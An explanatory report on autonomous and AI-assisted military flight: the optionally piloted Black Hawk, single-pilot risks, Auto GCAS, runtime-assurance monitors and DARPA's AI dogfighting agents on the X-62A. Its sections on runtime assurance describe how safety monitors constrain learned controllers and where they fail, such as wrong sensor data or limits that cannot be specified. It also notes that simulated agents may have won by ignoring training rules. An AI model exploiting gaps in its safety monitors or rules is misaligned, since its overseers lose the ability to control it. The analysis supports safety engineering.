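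In the last demonstration, a soldier without flight training commanded a simulated medical evacuation from inside the helicopter. The patient was moved to a crewed Black Hawk parked tail to tail with the first helicopter at a rough landing site.

The War Zone reports that a safety pilot was aboard every sortie. The exercise required one, partly because it took place in civilian-managed US airspace. Lockheed Martin's release does not mention the safety pilot, and Military Times' *Guardsman learns to fly autonomous Black Hawk in less than an hour* (2025), relying on the release, described the trailer flight as "entirely by remote control". The soldier may well have given all the commands, but a trained pilot was at the controls in case anything went wrong, so the exercise did not test what a soldier with an hour's training would do alone.

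An hour is remarkably little training, though it may be enough for routine deliveries. Learning to enter a destination is much easier than learning to recognise when the helicopter is about to do something unsafe. Bainbridge's point that the hard part of an operator's job comes up least often applies here. When The War Zone asked about parachute drops with people in the cabin and nobody in the cockpit, Bentley said that Sikorsky was comfortable with the software but that the decision was the customer's.

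### What the results can support

Lockheed Martin says the water trailer hook-up needed no pilot intervention, but it doesn't say how many times pilots intervened in the exercise as a whole, or how many attempts the six completed hook-ups took. Even if there were only six attempts, the sample is very small. A system that failed 40% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding six times in a row.

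The company's larger totals have a similar weakness. Lockheed Martin's *When Autonomy Flies the Mission* (2026) lists more than 1,000 flight hours, 500 successful demonstrations and 100 trained operators, with MATRIX installed on over 20 types of aircraft, but it does not list unsuccessful demonstrations. Even if there were no serious accidents in those 1,000 hours, that would not show that MATRIX was safer than the Gray Eagle, whose five-year average of about six Class A mishaps per 100,000 hours would predict only 0.06 in the same flying time.

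In its March announcement, the Army called the technology "robust and reliable" and, in the same sentence, ready for formal military evaluation, so it made the claim before that evaluation. The Army planned to test how well people could control the UH-60MX from the ground and how it performed by itself in complex missions. In April, Phillips and Sikorsky's general manager, Rich Benton, described what the Army hoped to learn but gave no results.

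Workload is the biggest gap in the evidence, since reducing it was one of the programme's original aims. The Army says that automating difficult manoeuvres "dramatically reduces pilot workload", but gives no measurement. It has the means to measure workload. Berger, Mansur and colleagues, at two Army research centres, put test pilots and operational pilots in a NASA motion simulator to compare workload with different levels of flight-control assistance, up to advanced fly-by-wire. A similar experiment with MATRIX could compare workload for two pilots, for one pilot with the software, and for one pilot after the software fails.

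Intervention data would need careful interpretation, because a cautious safety pilot may take over when the software would have handled the situation, while a trusting one may take over too late. A useful record would give the reason for each takeover and an engineer's judgement of what would have happened without it.

### One pilot aboard

Flying with one pilot poses a separate safety problem from flying with two or none, because the pilot and the software must each compensate for the other's failures.

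If MATRIX fails with two pilots aboard, they share the work of flying the helicopter. If it fails with nobody aboard, the Army may lose the helicopter, and people on the ground are also at risk. If it fails with one pilot aboard, that pilot loses the automated co-pilot and the autopilot at once, probably while dealing with whatever caused the failure. With only one pilot, the software also has to detect when that pilot can no longer fly safely.

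Airliner research covers both problems. In *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) studied large airliners with a single pilot for the whole flight. They concluded that the aircraft would have to be able to fly itself, choose an airport and land if the pilot collapsed. With that automation, the pilot would mostly monitor and would be there mainly to make decisions when something unexpected happened.

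The Black Hawk is ahead of airliners because it has already flown with nobody aboard, but its designers still have to work out when the software should take control. If the threshold is too high, an unconscious pilot may fly into a hill, and if it is too low, the software may lock out a healthy pilot who is making an unusual but necessary manoeuvre. An incapacitated pilot can also slump onto the stick, so the software has to be able to ignore the controls, which is dangerous if it has misjudged the pilot.

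No available device detects every form of incapacitation, according to the companion study of airliners in cruise by Rutten and colleagues. Cameras may struggle with sunglasses or changing light, and a button that the pilot must press regularly can interfere with other work. A fellow pilot is much better at detecting incapacitation but does not notice it instantly. In a 1971 experiment with simulated subtle incapacitation, detection took between 30 seconds and four minutes, averaging a minute and a half, in which a Black Hawk at 120 knots covers three nautical miles. That delay may be tolerable at cruising altitude, but not just above the trees.

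In US accident records from the 1980s, scheduled airlines had 51 cases of pilot incapacitation, and in each the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely. Charter and similar flights had 32 cases and 32 deaths, all in single-pilot operations. None of these aircraft had anything like MATRIX, so the figures support having a backup but do not show that it must be human.

A second pilot also catches mistakes. In the cruise study's simulator, a pilot alone with a medical emergency in the cabin chose the wrong diversion airport. The crew corrected this only after the resting pilot returned. Software can check a route for terrain or fuel, but programming it to detect that the pilot has misunderstood the situation is much harder. A lone pilot who checks their own decision may repeat the misunderstanding.

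### Where the airliner evidence carries over

Some of the airline findings have little relevance to a Black Hawk with only one pilot aboard. The cruise study assumed a second pilot was asleep nearby, so much of it concerns grogginess after waking and the briefing that follows.

Other findings apply more strongly to military helicopters. The lone airline pilot was at high altitude with the autopilot on and usually had plenty of time. A military helicopter pilot may be flying low, at night, among obstacles and under fire. Enemy fire can also incapacitate the pilot, a risk airlines hardly have to consider. A second pilot on the ground is a less reliable fallback than it is for airlines, because an enemy can jam the link. Rutten and colleagues doubted this fallback even for civil use, since a ground operator watching several flights might be bored for hours and then suddenly overloaded.

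Boredom was also a problem in the cockpit. In the cruise study, 80% of the crews reported high fatigue during the single-pilot segments, which lasted about two to two and a half hours, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. A short resupply flight is less monotonous, but a long one flown entirely by MATRIX could be almost as monotonous.

The same simulator work offers some support for smaller crews. Pilots alone in the cockpit rated their routine workload as comfortable or lower. Crews also handled an engine fire equally well whether or not their rest had been interrupted, but the second pilot was awake and back in the cockpit by then, so this is weak evidence for flying without a second pilot.

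One objection to single-pilot airliners applies less to military aircraft. Regulators require two pilots in large airliners partly because so many passengers could die, but they allow one pilot in some smaller aircraft with up to nineteen seats. A loaded Black Hawk falls within that limit. Armed forces also routinely fly single-seat fighters, although fighter pilots can eject and have no passengers to leave behind.

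AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that the European agency wants more research and new cockpit technology before going further with single-pilot operations. The Army does not need EASA's approval, but it faces the same engineering questions.

In the 1980s, the Army hoped to fly its next light helicopter, the LHX, with one pilot. Its analysts advised starting with two until simulations supported the change, and the resulting aircraft, the Comanche, had two seats. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) cites an early simulator study of advanced military helicopter cockpits, in which flying alone increased the test pilots' workload despite the better equipment. Today's software does far more than a 1980s cockpit could, so the result may not hold, but it is a good reason to measure workload before removing a pilot.

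### The case for smaller crews

Supporters can fairly reply that two-pilot crews also crash, and that tired pilots make mistakes a computer would not. Pilots often lose sight of the ground when the rotor kicks up dust or snow near landing. A fly-by-wire helicopter that holds its position automatically could prevent some of those accidents, however many pilots are aboard.

The strongest case for smaller crews is that they would put fewer pilots in danger and save pilots' limited flying hours. With no crew aboard, a commander could send supplies or try to evacuate casualties in conditions too dangerous for pilots. Evacuation is harder to justify than resupply because the patient still has to ride in the helicopter. The Army could also move empty helicopters between bases without a crew.

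Fewer pilots per flight would also suit the Army's plans. AVweb's *Army Receives First Optionally Piloted Black Hawk* links the delivery to a reorganisation that is cutting traditional aviation positions. FLYING's *Army Partners to Automate UH-60L Black Hawk* quotes a supporter of the Near Earth project who sees surplus UH-60Ls as affordable cargo aircraft because the Army already has people trained to maintain them.

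Most of these benefits come from having nobody aboard. Removing one of the two pilots halves the number at risk, but the other still has to fly into the danger. The better argument for the one-pilot setting is that some flights need a person's judgement on the spot, especially flights with passengers or without a dependable link. The Army could also keep both pilots and give one of them different work. FlightGlobal describes pilots becoming "mission managers" who oversee small drones launched from the helicopter. However, a pilot who is busy with drones will be slower to notice the other's mistakes.

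### A kit for the rest of the fleet

The UH-60MX is the main test aircraft for the Strategic Autonomy Flight Enabler (SAFE), the Army's plan for a universal autonomy kit. The Army wants to be able to fit the kit to hundreds of Black Hawks and build it into future aircraft. Lockheed Martin says it has installed MATRIX on the three Army models, the UH-60A, L and M. Converting a fleet is a larger job than fitting a kit to one helicopter of each model, particularly if every helicopter needs new flight controls.

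The MV-75, a tiltrotor that the Army plans to start fielding in fiscal 2030, should be easier to make autonomous because it will have fly-by-wire from the start. Phillips expects the Black Hawk work to speed up that development. Near Earth's kit gives the Army another option for the older helicopters. *Autonomous Black Hawk Demonstrates Obstacle Avoidance* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the kit's flight tests in Tennessee included autonomous landings, terrain following and mission changes sent remotely.

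Sikorsky is also offering a Black Hawk that flies only without a pilot. Its U-Hawk prototype has a loading ramp and clamshell doors instead of a cockpit, and 25% more cargo space than a UH-60L. An optionally piloted helicopter has to carry seats, instruments and controls on every flight, and Sikorsky has acknowledged that keeping it fit for a crew adds requirements and costs. Benton expects the UH-60MX tests to help the Army decide how many optionally piloted Black Hawks are worth having.

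## Automatic ground collision avoidance: software that takes control from the pilot

In the Reaper and the experimental Black Hawk, a person supervises software that is flying the aircraft. With the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a fighter pilot flies the jet, and the software checks whether the jet can still pull up in time to avoid the ground. Just before it would be too late, the software takes the controls, rolls the jet upright and pulls up. It returns control to the pilot once the jet is clear.

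The US Air Force began fitting the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to F-16s in September 2014 and to F-35s in 2019. Although engineers wrote its rules by hand and it flies in crewed jets, it is relevant here because it can override a pilot and has done so in everyday service for more than a decade.

The system is meant to prevent crashes in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. The pilot may have passed out from high g-forces, lost track of which way is up, or concentrated too long on a target. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* gives the same share of deaths but attributes about half of F-16 losses to ground collisions. The 26% figure may cover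 more types of aircraft.

### Why a warning was not enough

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a training flight over Arizona in May 2016. An F-16 student passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the jet went into a dive. It fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another jet, radioed "two recover" three times, and the cockpit warning system sounded an altitude warning and then a pull-up warning. The student could not respond. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder.

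Warnings also have a poor record of preventing crashes when the pilot is awake. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, a report sponsored by the US civil aviation regulator, say that light aircraft fly into the ground too often even when they carry terrain warnings. On fighters, they write, the automatic system significantly reduced these crashes where manual systems had fallen short. The report draws on tests of an experimental civil version connected to a commercial autopilot. This version made few unnecessary recoveries, but its 53 flights totalled only 61.3 hours.

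### How late the pull-up can start

Auto GCAS works out the jet's position from GPS and other navigation data and looks up the surrounding terrain in a stored digital map. It then predicts the path the jet would follow if the recovery began immediately. The pilot keeps control if that path clears the mapped terrain by a set margin; otherwise, the recovery begins.

A simplified calculation shows how little time this leaves. A jet pulling out of a dive follows roughly the arc of a circle. If v is its speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and n is the pull in multiples of g, the radius is approximately

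r ≈ v² / (g(n − 1))

and the height lost in a dive at angle γ below the horizontal is

h = r(1 − cos γ).

A jet pulling 5 g at 600 knots (309 metres per second) follows an arc with a radius of about 2,430 metres. From a 50-degree dive, it loses about 870 metres, or a little over 2,800 feet, before levelling out. The jet is descending at about 780 feet per second when the pull-up begins, so the pull-up has to start at least 3.7 seconds before the jet would otherwise hit the ground.

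This estimate assumes flat ground, constant speed, level wings and a 5 g pull that starts instantly. The formula for the radius also treats gravity as if it directly opposed the pull throughout the arc, which is true only at the bottom. Correcting that reduces the height lost to about 2,730 feet. The time needed to roll and build up g matters much more, because the jet loses another 780 feet for each second before it starts to pull out. Speed matters most. Halving it to 300 knots cuts the height lost to a quarter, about 700 feet.

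The F-16 version always uses the same manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull. Engineers can verify one fixed manoeuvre in advance, the onboard computer can predict it quickly, and pilots recognise it because they are trained to recover the same way. In some valleys, though, a later and gentler turn would also clear the terrain.

### Do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions

The designers ranked their requirements in that order, with preventing collisions last. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem backwards for a collision avoidance system, but report that the order was critical to its acceptance.

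"Do no harm" came first because software that can pull 5 g without the pilot's permission can also cause an accident. Auto GCAS must not start a recovery during aerial refuelling, when the jet is within metres of a tanker. It must also stay inactive if the jet is too slow or its nose is too high relative to the airflow, since a hard pull could then make the jet uncontrollable. A failure in any subsystem that supports Auto GCAS also blocks it.

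The "do not interfere" rule protects the mission. For example, the software must not activate during a landing, when the pilot is approaching the ground on purpose. Both rules leave gaps in protection, so the system does not help a pilot who gets too slow near the ground or misjudges a landing.

Fighter pilots fly low and dive at the ground on purpose, so the software must distinguish these manoeuvres from ones that would end in a crash. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. They then rated the timing and their own anxiety. For each recovery, the designers calculated how much longer the pilot could have waited before the jet would have scraped the ground. They used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds, and classed an automatic recovery that started with less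 than that remaining as nuisance-free, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

In the example above, the jet loses about 1,160 feet in 1.5 seconds. To meet the criterion and still save the jet, the software has to start pulling up between roughly 4,000 and 2,800 feet.

One pilot interviewed during development said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Real emergencies are so rare that false recoveries would far outnumber them even at a low rate. The Air Force Research Laboratory counted ten saved aircraft by July 2020, or fewer than two a year. If 600 F-16s each fly 200 hours a year, that is about one aircraft saved per 70,000 flight hours. A false recovery every 1,000 hours would be about 70 times as common as a real one.

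Testers looked for false alarms as well as successful recoveries. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* reports more than 1,600 automatic recoveries in over 141 flight hours. The tests included re-creations of typical F-16 accidents and very low flights meant to provoke unnecessary recoveries. An engineer aboard the last flight said he could see dirt flying up from the desert floor, yet the system did not activate.

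### What the pilot can still do

The pilot can interrupt a recovery, start one manually or turn the system off. The system has two protection levels. The normal level's safety margins suit most flying, and the minimum level shrinks them for very low flight, which reduces protection. Symbols on the head-up display, the glass screen in front of the pilot, show when the software is taking over.

The pilot is on the loop but has only seconds to intervene during a recovery, and the pilots who need it most are unconscious or looking at something else. Pilots therefore exercise control mainly beforehand, by choosing whether to leave the system on and at which level.

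This division of work avoids much of the problem Bainbridge described, because the computer does the monitoring. The pilot doesn't have to supervise Auto GCAS during the flight, and keeps practising manual flying.

### The record

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the latest official count, crediting the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, gives 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. Neither total is dated, so Lockheed Martin's may be more recent. Each total includes one more pilot than aircraft, presumably because one of the jets was a two-seater.

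The laboratory has referred to "confirmed" saves without explaining how it confirms them. The aircraft record data on every automatic recovery, which would let investigators reconstruct the dive, but they would still have to judge whether the pilot was about to pull up anyway. That is easy when the pilot was unconscious, as in Arizona, but harder in a case like the first save. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the software pulled that pilot out of a steep strafing attack a split second before impact. The nuisance criterion helps here too, because a recovery that late suggests the pilot had missed the moment to act, though an occasional save may still involve a pilot who would have pulled up in time.

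Comparing crash rates in similar jets with and without the system would be stronger evidence than a list of saves. The laboratory also says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of the F-16's fatal ground collisions, but a dozen saves cannot establish a figure that precise. Establishing it would require a complete count of the crashes that the system failed to prevent.

Auto GCAS does not prevent mid-air collisions, which account for about 24% of F-16 losses. Kevin Price, a retired F-16 pilot at the laboratory, said the Air Force had lost an average of one F-16 a year to them, although the last such losses were in 2016. The laboratory has developed a system to prevent both ground and mid-air collisions and tested it successfully in 2017. But the system requires each jet to broadcast its position to the others, and before the summer of 2022 the Air Force still had no suitable fast, encrypted data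 link for it.

Many fighters also fly without Auto GCAS. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* reports that a Taiwanese jet was lost on a night flight on 6 January 2026. Taiwan had upgraded 139 older F-16s without adding Auto GCAS, because their analogue flight controls would have needed rewiring, structural work and a special computer. Before he disappeared, the pilot reported that his mission computer had failed and that he could no longer see his flight path or altitude.

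Taiwan responded by asking the United States to speed up installation of Auto GCAS, but reports from Taiwan suggest that the older jets may not all have it until 2028. It is not certain that the system would have saved this pilot. If it had depended on data from the failed computer, it would have switched itself off under the "do no harm" rule.

Other air arms have been slower to adopt Auto GCAS than its record might suggest. Sweden was an early partner, and in 1998 Swihart, Barfield and colleagues were considering the system for the Swedish JAS 39 as well as the F-16 (*Results of a Joint US/Swedish Auto Ground Collision Avoidance System Program*). The US Navy is only now about to start installing it on Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

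### What pilots thought of it

Joseph Lyons, who studies trust at the Air Force Research Laboratory, said pilots did not really like the idea at first, according to Air University's *Performance wing team researches human machine trust*. He and other researchers studied how pilots' views changed once the system was in service.

In the earliest work, *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues conducted a case study of the experimental test pilots who tested the system. Research on these pilots found that trust depended on infrequent nuisance activations, recoveries similar to what the pilot would have done, and training that demonstrated the system's reliability. Hobbs and colleagues add that having an off switch increased trust, as did knowing that the system was 98% reliable.

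Test pilots are unusual because they see how a system works and can ask its designers to change it. The later studies covered operational pilots. *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology* (Lyons, Ho et al., 2016) examined the basis for their trust. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler et al., 2017) reported on the first year of a longer study, which included interviews with F-16 pilots. According to laboratory slides published by the National Academies, researchers interviewed or surveyed about 500 F-16 pilots in total from 2015 to 2018.

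That is a large sample for research on fighter pilots, and these pilots were judging a system that might take control of their own jets. But interviews and surveys record opinions, and a better measure of what pilots do would be how often they turn the system off or choose the minimum setting.

The researchers also wanted pilots' trust to match what the system could do, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*. A pilot who comes to rely on Auto GCAS may dive more steeply or pay less attention to altitude, which would offset some of the safety it adds. Checking for this would require flight data from before and after the system was installed.

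### Runtime assurance

Auto GCAS is an example of runtime assurance, in which a simple system limits what a more complicated one can do. The usual design has four parts, and the right-hand column of the table shows how they might apply to an uncrewed jet flown by a trained network.

| Part | In Auto GCAS | In a jet flown by a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Main controller | The pilot | The network |
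| Monitor | Compares the predicted recovery path with the terrain map | Checks terrain, distance from other aircraft and the edge of the permitted area |
| Backup controller | Rolls to wings level and pulls 5 g | Climbs, turns away or flies a safe circle |
| Switching rule | Takes over at the last safe moment and hands back when clear | The same, or keeps the backup in control until an operator resets it |

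The monitor has to check whether the aircraft can still avoid breaking a limit, as well as whether it has already broken one. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time. A car at distance d from the wall, with maximum braking a, is safe only if its speed v satisfies v² ≤ 2ad. With braking of 8 metres per second squared, a car at 100 miles per hour needs about 125 metres to stop. Similarly, a diving jet is safe only if its height above the ground is greater than the h given by the pull-up formula.

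The monitor can apply this test without knowing how the main controller works. Suppose the backup controller can still get the aircraft to safety from its current position. When the main controller issues a command, the monitor calculates where that would put the aircraft a moment later and simulates the backup manoeuvre from that point. If the simulated path breaks no limit and ends in a state that the aircraft can safely maintain, such as a holding circle, the monitor lets the command through. If not, the backup controller takes over immediately, while it can still get the aircraft to safety.

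Every command that passes the test leaves an escape available, so the next step also starts from a safe state. This holds whether the command came from a pilot, a trained network or a faulty program. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the backup and the switch, but they don't have to prove anything about the main controller or repeat the proof when someone updates it. This is especially valuable for learned software, and engineers have put safety limits of this general kind around the AI agents that fly the X-62A test jet.

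Some designs change the main controller's command just enough to keep the aircraft within its limits, instead of switching abruptly to the backup. This approach gives smoother flight but requires more computation, which may be a problem on an older aircraft.

Designers can also put a monitor at each level of control. One might keep the aircraft stable, another check its route, and a third check how a mission planner assigns tasks. Separate monitors are easier to verify, but they can call for conflicting actions. If an aircraft is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted area, it may have to avoid the ground first and cross the boundary. A single system that considers both limits could find a better escape, but it would need far more resources.

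Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller would do, because it adds cost and more parts that can fail or come under cyberattack. They also say runtime assurance is no substitute for some confidence in the main controller. If a network keeps flying towards the ground, the backup will keep rescuing the aircraft, but the mission will fail.

### Where the guarantee fails

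The proof holds only if the monitor's information is correct. If Auto GCAS's stored map shows a ridge lower than it is, the recovery may start too late, and if the map shows the ridge too high, the pilot gets a nuisance recovery. LeClair and colleagues list badly managed databases among the problems that could undermine a civil version.

A sensor fault can be worse, because it can make Auto GCAS cause a crash. If the navigation system gives the wrong direction for up, Auto GCAS could roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. The software therefore checks that its components are still sending signals and that their readings are plausible. These checks should catch a dead sensor or an absurd reading, but they may miss a position that is wrong by half a mile, because it can still look plausible.

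The prediction can also be wrong. A damaged jet may not be able to pull 5 g, for example, and small errors grow the further ahead the software predicts. Designers can add safety margins, but larger margins bring back the nuisance recoveries that pilots dislike.

A monitor needs a condition that a computer can calculate from measurements, such as keeping two aircraft at least 30 metres apart. Engineers cannot write such a condition for some limits, and writing one is hard even for ordinary flight. Hobbs and colleagues quote a description of specification as "difficult, unglamorous, and arguably the biggest bottleneck" in checking autonomous systems.

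Whether a target is lawful cannot be reduced to such a condition. It can depend on whether a person is fighting or surrendering, or on whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. No sensor measures these things, and two competent lawyers may disagree about them. The backup is also a problem, because holding fire, the obvious choice, could leave friendly troops without protection.

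Engineers can still write narrower rules, such as blocking weapon release outside a marked area or without a signal that a person has approved it. A monitor could enforce both rules reliably, but it would allow an unlawful attack inside the area if the person approving it made a mistake.

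## AI agents flying fighter jets with a safety pilot aboard

Auto GCAS takes control from a fighter pilot for a few seconds. The X-62A is a modified F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. A trained neural network, which engineers call an agent, flies it through a mock dogfight, and a pilot aboard can take back control.

The safety pilots did not use their disengage switch during the September 2023 dogfights. This is good evidence that the Air Force could run a dangerous experiment safely, but much weaker evidence of how the agents would fly in combat or without a safety pilot aboard.

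### Learning to dogfight in a simulator

DARPA began the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme in 2019 to develop software that could handle the manoeuvring in a close-range fight while the pilot managed the wider battle, and to build pilots' trust in that software. Dogfighting is dangerous for people, but it suits machine learning because the physics are known and there is a clear winner. Tim Grayson, a DARPA office director, called it "a closed-world problem" in Aviation Week and said machines were still a long way from managing a battle.

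The agents first fought in a simulated arena, which Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory built for the AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020. They fought each other, and the winner then fought a human pilot, according to the laboratory's *AlphaDogfight Trials*.

Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe how Lockheed Martin's entry learned. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts its parameters so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. This agent set the simulated jet's aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle inputs 50 times a second. To score, it had to keep its opponent inside a narrow cone ahead of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

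D = (3000 − d) / 2500.

The scoring favoured getting very close to the opponent, because an agent did 0.4 units of damage per second from 2,000 feet away and 1 unit per second from 500 feet.

An untrained agent almost never gets into a firing position by chance, so one rewarded only for damage might learn nothing. The Lockheed Martin team therefore used expert knowledge of dogfighting to add rewards for intermediate progress. They trained three networks with different rewards, each for particular situations in a fight, and a fourth to choose among them from moment to moment.

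The agent that came second in the tournament beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0, and the winning agent, from Heron Systems, beat a human pilot 5–0 in the final event. Five fights are too few to measure an agent's advantage precisely, since an agent that won only 55% of its fights would win five in a row about one time in 20. The simulator also gave the agents the opponent's exact position, speed and remaining health, whereas a pilot in a real dogfight has to judge most of the opponent's movements by eye. Daniel Javorsek, who then ran ACE, said that the AI had beaten a human pilot "in this limited environment" (DARPA, 2020).

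The simulated fights also had few safety rules. An agent lost if it went below 1,000 feet, but Defense News reports that developers had not yet trained the agents to avoid breaking the jet or to follow combat training rules. Those rules include minimum distances and limits on head-on attacks, so that pilots do not kill each other in practice. An agent that ignores them can take shots that human pilots have learned to avoid, which may explain some of the winning margin.

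### How commands reached the controls

The Air Force Test Pilot School operates the X-62A, also called VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, described it in Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* as an entire simulator laboratory "crammed" into an F-16. An upgrade called the System for Autonomous Control of Simulation prepared it for AI agents.

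DARPA did not explain in detail in its announcements how the dogfighting agents were connected to the controls. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes one possible arrangement, in a simulation of the X-62A. A network trained by reinforcement learning output commands for throttle, roll rate and g-load. Safety software changed the commands if they would lead to a collision, then passed them to the jet's flight controls. The network did not move the control surfaces directly, but a command for too much g at the wrong moment could still cause an accident.

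Before the live flights, developers added limits to keep the agents from overloading the airframe, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. They also trained and tested the agents on collision avoidance, training rules and clear lines of fire. Such training makes violations less likely but cannot rule them out. DARPA described the work as coming "in advance of formal verification methods", according to DefenseScoop (2024).

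A separate limiter can block a dangerous command whatever the agent has learned. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe one that they tested on the X-62A in September 2024, a year after the dogfights. Their software, Guardrails, is a form of runtime assurance whose backup manoeuvre might be a return to level flight. As the jet approaches a limit, the software blends the pilot's command with the backup command:

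u = (1 − λ)u_pilot + λu_backup.

Well inside the limits, λ is 0 and the pilot has full control. It rises towards 1 near the edge, where the backup takes over. The pilot therefore keeps some influence for longer than under Auto GCAS.

Guardrails enforced limits on g, altitude and position in 14 test scenarios over five flights, even when the pilot tried to break them. Such attempts test the software harder than an agent that seldom approaches the limits would. But a human made all the inputs, so the flights did not test Guardrails with a learned agent in control.

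The safety pilots were the final protection. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), an Air Force account, notes that they could disengage the AI independently. This matters because a switch that relied on the agent's own software could fail along with it.

### The flights of 2022 and 2023

EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins laboratory flew their AI agents on the X-62A in December 2022. The agents faced simulated opponents and used simulated weapons. DARPA had planned to test on smaller aircraft first but went straight to the full-size jet, which saved a year or more, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, by then ACE's manager, reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he did not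 specify.

Defense News reports 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, while Air & Space Forces Magazine reports 21 before the dogfights began. During the campaign, engineers changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. They sometimes updated it overnight for a flight the next morning, and they could also load changes during a flight.

In September 2023 the agents flew the X-62A against a crewed F-16 over about two weeks. They began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to attacks, including nose-to-nose passes. Some fights started with one jet at a disadvantage. Two pilots aboard the X-62A monitored its systems and switched between agents. DARPA says the agents broke no training rules.

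DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes these as the first flights to pit an AI-flown F-16 against a human-piloted one at close range. They may not have been the first live fights between an AI and a human, because *Flying* mentions a reported Chinese test in March 2023 in which an AI-flown aircraft faced one that a person controlled from the ground.

Officials cited national security in declining to say who won the dogfights, and Hefron told reporters that the question did not capture the nuance of the tests, according to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. The missing results make the safety record harder to interpret, because an agent that kept its distance and never pressed an attack would also give its safety pilots little reason to intervene.

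### What "no intervention" proves

Kohler's claim covers only the dogfights, but Defense News and Air & Space Forces Magazine say the pilots never had to take over from the AI during the test campaign. Even if that is true of all 21 flights, the sample is small. If the agents needed a takeover on 13% of flights, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 21 flights.

That calculation also wrongly treats the flights as repeated tests of the same software. Engineers changed an average of nearly 5,000 lines of code per flight, and the crews switched between several developers' agents, so each version flew far fewer than 21 times. One version's success is only partial evidence of how the next will perform.

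The test team also chose the conditions, building up slowly from defensive flying and planning how each fight would start, as a responsible team would. The human opponents were colleagues following the same training rules. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises the X-62A's tests for leaving out real-world sensors, contested environments and uncooperative opponents. An enemy pilot would try to create situations that the agent had not met in training.

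A count of takeovers also leaves out anything the automatic limits corrected. If a limiter reduced an agent's g or turned the jet away from a boundary, the crew might have had no reason to take over. The number of times the limits activated would be more informative.

Hefron told Defense News that the tests were meant to show that "we can safely test these AI agents" in air combat, a more modest aim than some headlines suggested. The flights support that claim well, but they do not amount to flight certification. Col. James Valpiani, then head of the Test Pilot School, said in 2024 that there was no path to certifying an aircraft controlled by machine learning.

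### How quickly a safety pilot would have to act

Kohler reports that the jets came as close as 2,000 feet "at 1,200 miles per hour" but does not say whether this was one jet's speed or the two jets' closing speed. Defense News treats it as the jets' own speed, and Air & Space Forces Magazine gives Mach 2.

In a dogfight, 1,200 mph is more plausible as a closing speed than as the speed of a single jet. A jet in a level 9 g turn has a turning radius of about two miles at 1,200 mph, but only about half a mile at 600 mph. Two jets flying straight at each other at 600 mph each would close at 1,200 mph.

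That is 1,760 feet per second, so two jets 2,000 feet apart on a collision course would meet in 1.1 seconds. If 2,000 feet was the closest they came, they were not on a collision course. But if an agent had turned towards the other jet at that distance, the safety pilot would have had about a second to notice, disengage the agent and fly clear.

If the pilot used half of that second to react, and the jet then accelerated sideways at 5 g with no delay, it would move about 8 metres before the jets met, less than an F-16's wingspan. A real jet would move less because it needs time to respond. The designers of Auto GCAS assumed that an alert pilot would already have acted by the time 1.5 seconds remained.

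A safety pilot can therefore prevent a collision only by acting before it looks certain. The crew has to agree in advance on a minimum distance or a closing rate at which to disengage, even if the agent might have been about to turn away. Below that distance, the crew depends on the limits in the software and on the other pilot.

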